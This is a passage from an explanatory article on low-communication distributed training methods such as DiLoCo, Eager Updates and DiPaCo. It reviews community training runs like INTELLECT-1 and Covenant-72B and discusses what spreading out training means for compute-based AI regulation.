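After pretraining, developers train a model further on dialogues and worked examples to make it useful, and a flaw that barely shows in pretraining could matter more then. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) added the original DiLoCo to nanochat, a small open-source project that covers every stage of building a chatbot, and found such a flaw.

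| | Nanochat study | Google's 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 550 million parameters | 5 billion parameters |
| Islands | 8, with one GPU each | 8, with many chips each |
| Exchange in pretraining | Whole model every 100 steps | One of 24 fragments every step |
| Result of pretraining | Clearly behind data-parallel | About equal |
| Knowledge test after all stages | 24.7% against 33.0% | 18.6% against 21.4% |
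| Math test after all stages | 4.5% against 5.6% | 35.4% against 23.8% |

The last two rows give DiLoCo's score first. The two studies used different knowledge tests, so only the gap within each column is meaningful. In the nanochat study, 24.7% is about what a model would get by guessing among four answers. Switching to data-parallel training for the later stages did not help. Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo had distorted the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

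A simpler explanation is that their DiLoCo model was already worse after pretraining, with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the data-parallel model's. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only about 0.05 at the same model size with eight islands, although their islands synchronized more often. The nanochat version was therefore probably a poorly tuned or otherwise weak case of DiLoCo. Even the data-parallel model was only a little better than guessing, so a somewhat weaker model might easily fail to beat guessing at all.

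Douillard, Rush and colleagues similarly argue that later training does not close a gap left by pretraining, so it is better to avoid the gap. Their two Decoupled DiLoCo models went through the same later stages as the data-parallel model and did about as well on multilingual and coding tests. They did better on math, even with simulated failures (28.7% against 23.8%), but both scored about three points lower on the knowledge test. The results rule out a general collapse at 5 billion parameters, but the lower knowledge score is worth testing on larger models.

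### Distant sites in late 2026

The industry is spending heavily on better networks, the older remedy. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect clusters across regions, and that software is becoming more important in such systems.

Also in November 2026, the company Core Automation described a training run across sites about 9,000 miles apart. A signal takes roughly 72 milliseconds to cover that distance in fiber, a small delay for a training step that lasts several seconds. This is the company's own account, so it is better evidence that such a run is possible than that it is efficient. Core Automation also points out that software cannot bring power to an unfinished site. Decoupled training can use chips that already have electricity, wherever they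 are, but a company short of power still has to wait for the grid or build its own supply.

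## Community-run training and its policy questions

Google's training runs connect sites that one company owns. In principle, the same methods could let people without a data center pool their machines to train a model, which is decentralized training in the strict sense. Douillard has mentioned this idea several times, but it has not been his main subject.

The 2023 paper, which drew on federated learning, had already mentioned volunteers' machines. Douillard and colleagues varied the number of islands during training to simulate a changing supply of chips. Going from four islands to eight halfway through gave about the same result as going from eight to four, so the total compute mattered more than when it was available. This is encouraging for volunteer projects, whose members can't promise to stay.

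Douillard later praised INTELLECT-1, a model that 30 contributors trained over the internet with DiLoCo in 2024. In early 2025, he called 400 Mbit/s "consumer-grade bandwidth".

### Eager Updates

The 400 Mbit/s figure comes from Eager Updates, a variant of Streaming DiLoCo. In Streaming DiLoCo, an update should arrive within about five training steps. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) allows it a whole round, which can last 100 steps, so a much slower link can deliver it in time.

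The simplest way to do this is to apply all the updates one round late, but that works badly. On a model with 500 million parameters, it raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.01. Each island does have one piece of fresh information, though: the changes it has just made itself. With Eager Updates, island *i* combines these with the late updates from the other islands:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_i^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\Delta_i^{(t)} + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_j^{(t-1)}\right)$$

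Here *k* is the number of islands and Δⱼ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ is the change island *j* made in the previous round. This brought the loss back down to 2.69.

Kale and colleagues then simulated a model with 100 billion parameters and asked how much bandwidth would keep the chips computing 99% of the time. Data-parallel training needed 471.5 Gbit/s, while Streaming DiLoCo needed 1.4 Gbit/s and Eager Updates 0.4 Gbit/s. The two DiLoCo figures assume 4-bit updates and 100 steps between exchanges.

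The real training runs used at most 1 billion parameters and two islands. With 100 steps between exchanges, Eager Updates reached a loss of 2.52, compared with 2.49 for data-parallel training. With 30 steps, the loss was 2.50, but the simulated bandwidth for the larger model rose to 0.9 Gbit/s. Using the lowest bandwidth therefore slightly reduces quality.

### What a home computer lacks

The islands Kale and colleagues have in mind are data centers. In their simulation, a training step on the 100-billion-parameter model takes 4.9 seconds, which requires many chips in each island. A household connection might be enough to link two such sites, but that doesn't mean a household computer could do the training.

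Memory is the first obstacle, because every DiLoCo island holds a full copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 GB. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, which add 800 GB at the usual 32 bits. Most consumer graphics cards have 32 GB or less.

Home computers are also slow. According to *Training AI models might not need enormous data centres*, one of NVIDIA's most capable chips is roughly as powerful as 300 top-end iPhones. Douillard's bandwidth figure is optimistic too, since Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at around 60 Mbit/s, less than a sixth of that figure. Slow computers would have more time to send each update, but they would take far too long to train a large model.

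Pluralis avoids the memory problem by splitting a model's layers among machines, so no machine has to hold all of them. According to Epoch AI, it has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a volunteer network.

Reinforcement learning suits home computers better because most of the machines only generate attempts at problems. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that one Apple M3 Ultra computer, with up to 512 GB of memory, can run a model with 671 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines that generated attempts. The benefit is uncertain, because Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the finished model seemed to do worse than the one it started from.

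### DiPaCo: a model that no worker holds whole

Douillard had already worked on a design that avoids full copies. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *DiPaCo*, divided a language model into levels, with several interchangeable modules at each level. A module is a block of layers. Choosing one module from each level gives a path, which works as a small language model by itself. If level *l* has *K*ₗ modules, the number of possible paths is

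$$P = \prod_{l=1}^{L} K_l$$

so two levels with 16 modules each give 256 paths.

Before the main training run, the researchers sort documents by their first 32 tokens and assign each group to a path. Each worker trains one path on that path's documents. Every few hundred steps, workers whose paths share a module use DiLoCo's outer step to merge their changes to that module. A worker needs to store only its own path, and the finished model also runs one path at a time.

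In the main experiment, a model with 256 paths, each of 150 million parameters, matched the perplexity of a conventional model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training took 45% less time, and each island had an eighth as many chips as the conventional run. To close the remaining gap, the researchers kept each path's best version from training and let the model switch paths every 64 tokens when in use.

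To reach this speed, DiPaCo's 256 paths used roughly 20 times as much compute as the conventional model, counting the parameters trained at each step. Douillard and colleagues warn that this makes the comparison unusual. Their design assumes that compute is cheap and communication is expensive. They acknowledge that this was unrealistic in 2024, but thought it might become realistic soon.

DiPaCo also addresses a weakness of DiLoCo, which gains little from additional islands. These are perplexities for the same number of training steps, so lower is better:

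| What the islands share | 8 islands | 64 islands |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model (DiLoCo) | 15.02 | 14.96 |
| Some modules (DiPaCo) | 14.86 | 13.37 |
| Nothing (separate small models) | 14.62 | 12.76 |

In the last row, separate models that never communicated did better than DiPaCo paths with shared modules. But with more than 64 separate models, they began to overfit, learning their small portions of text too closely. A version of DiPaCo that shared some modules and kept others private did slightly better than separate models, at 12.70 with 64 paths.

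This partly solves the problem of home computers. A path with 150 million parameters would fit on an ordinary graphics card, but a useful modern model would probably need much larger paths. The experiments also ran on data-center chips in Google's infrastructure.

The paper's long-term goal is the closest Douillard has come to describing a model built by many parties. He and his colleagues imagine a network of paths for different tasks, "each designed by different researchers", that occasionally exchange information across the world. They also complain that today's models make it hard to draw on researchers outside a single organization. The 2025 ICLR workshop that Douillard closed had the same themes.

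### The community runs so far

Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, tested DiLoCo on a much larger scale than the 2023 paper had. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run on three continents that produced a 10-billion-parameter model. Companies and individuals contributed the machines, each of which had eight NVIDIA H100 chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports a model seven times as large, trained in the largest community run at the time.

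| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Machines contributing at once | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Who could join | Approved contributors | Anyone with the hardware |
| Training between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per exchange | About 8 minutes | 70 seconds |
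| Share of time spent computing | 83% | 94.5% |

The INTELLECT-1 timings are for training across all three continents. Within the United States, an exchange took under two minutes and the chips spent 96% of their time computing. Training usually continued smoothly when machines left, but losing four of 12 at once made it unstable, and the team had to return to a saved version.

Neither project resembles a network of home computers. The Economist reports that each INTELLECT-1 cluster of eight chips cost $600,000, or $18 million for all 30. No more than 14 were online at once, so at most about $8.4 million of hardware was in use at any time. Anyone could join Covenant-72B, but it required newer chips, and an average of only 17 machines contributed to each round.

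Covenant-72B was trained over modest connections, with 500 Mbit/s downloads and 110 Mbit/s uploads. The run used SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo that sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers in an update, at 2 bits each, and saves the remainder for later rounds. This supports Douillard's remark about consumer-grade bandwidth for a 72-billion-parameter model, as long as each participant has data-center chips.

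Open participation also means that strangers can send useless or harmful updates. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether participants had trained on the text assigned to them. A blockchain-based system rewarded useful work.

The models were respectable but dated. The Economist compared INTELLECT-1 with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% after pretraining, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 scored 45.3% and 54.8%. The comparison is fairer after later training, when INTELLECT-1 scored 49.9% against their 47.2% and 53.5%, though Llama 2 had trained on twice as much text. Covenant-72B roughly matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model nearly three years older. It scored 67.1% on MMLU after pretraining, compared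 with 65.6% for Llama 2, but did worse on several tests of common sense.

### How far training over the internet can scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. The compute used in internet runs was growing around 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

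Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last that long. It thinks bandwidth is a solvable problem, and that the harder part is finding enough chips. To estimate how many a community could gather, it looked at two older networks:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a 100-day training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is similar to the compute behind GPT-4's generation of models.
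- Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data center, which could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

Epoch AI concluded from these cases that existing training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but would probably not reach the frontier this decade. The upper figure seems high. Bitcoin's specialized machines can't train language models, so the comparison shows only how much money a decentralized network can attract if it pays its members well.

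More participants would also make training less efficient. If the penalty that Epoch AI estimated for running DiLoCo on eight islands kept growing at the same rate, a run with 10,000 islands would need six times as much compute as a centralized one. This is a rough guess, because no one has tested DiLoCo on close to that many islands. It suggests that many small contributors would do worse than a few well-equipped ones with the same total compute.

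### Engineering aims and political aims

In his posts and papers, Douillard presents spreading out training as a way to deal with engineering problems: power, cables, bandwidth and hardware failures. Epoch AI similarly attributes Google's interest in these methods to the chance to reuse older hardware and tolerate faults. It expects frontier companies to keep building data centers because data centers are more efficient.

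Vincent Weisser, the founder of Prime Intellect, has a political aim. He says in the same Economist article that quotes Douillard's forecast that it is extremely important that AI is "not in the hands of one nation, one corporation". Jaghouar and colleagues make the same case at more length in the INTELLECT-1 report, arguing that concentrated computing power creates points of control and raises the risk of misuse, and that open projects can compete only if they pool chips on a much larger scale.

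Douillard praised Prime Intellect's work, which built on DiLoCo, but he could welcome a large test of his method without sharing Weisser's political aim. The DiPaCo paper, which he co-wrote, describes collaboration between researchers, which would be possible even if large companies still owned most of the chips. Douillard has made no known public statement on AI regulation, and the lack of one is not evidence that he supports or opposes it.

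### What others conclude about regulation

Frontier training needs huge clusters, which are easy to find and belong to few owners, and many proposals for overseeing AI rely on this. Kryś and colleagues examine what happens to these proposals as training spreads out. They consider distributed and decentralized training separately because the two raise different problems.

When one organization spreads a training run across several cloud providers, each provider may be unable to see the run's full size. This would weaken rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute. Kryś and colleagues suggest that providers check their customers' identities and share information, but think work on such measures is too slow.

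Decentralized training could leave regulators with no one to hold responsible or order to stop. This was still a prospect in 2025, as no project had become fully decentralized. Covenant-72B is more open than earlier runs but still depends on a validator and a commercial storage service.

Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that governments should discourage decentralized training. It could make power over AI less concentrated and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They also expect control over chips to remain important, because low-communication methods change where the chips can be without reducing how many a developer needs. Large companies can adopt any improvement that community projects discover.

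Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, are less worried. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even if they spread the training across many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of compute.

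This addresses the problem of distributed training well, which is mostly what the article means by "decentralized". It addresses community runs less completely, although those are still far too small to train a frontier model. Transformer adds that secret sites would need conspicuous fiber construction to connect them, but this argument weakens as methods like DiLoCo reduce the bandwidth needed. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

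*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view that frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also discusses Mueller, a sceptic who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Heim and Pilz's point about ownership is a strong reply for now, since a frontier model needs far more chips than most organizations can obtain.

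The more immediate question is how to regulate models below the frontier. Epoch AI points out that if regulators depend on large data centers to enforce their rules, community projects limit which models those rules can reach. When the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, it presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³, a twentieth of the threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. If community runs kept growing at the rate Epoch AI found, they would roughly reach the threshold in one more year, years before they could catch up with the frontier.
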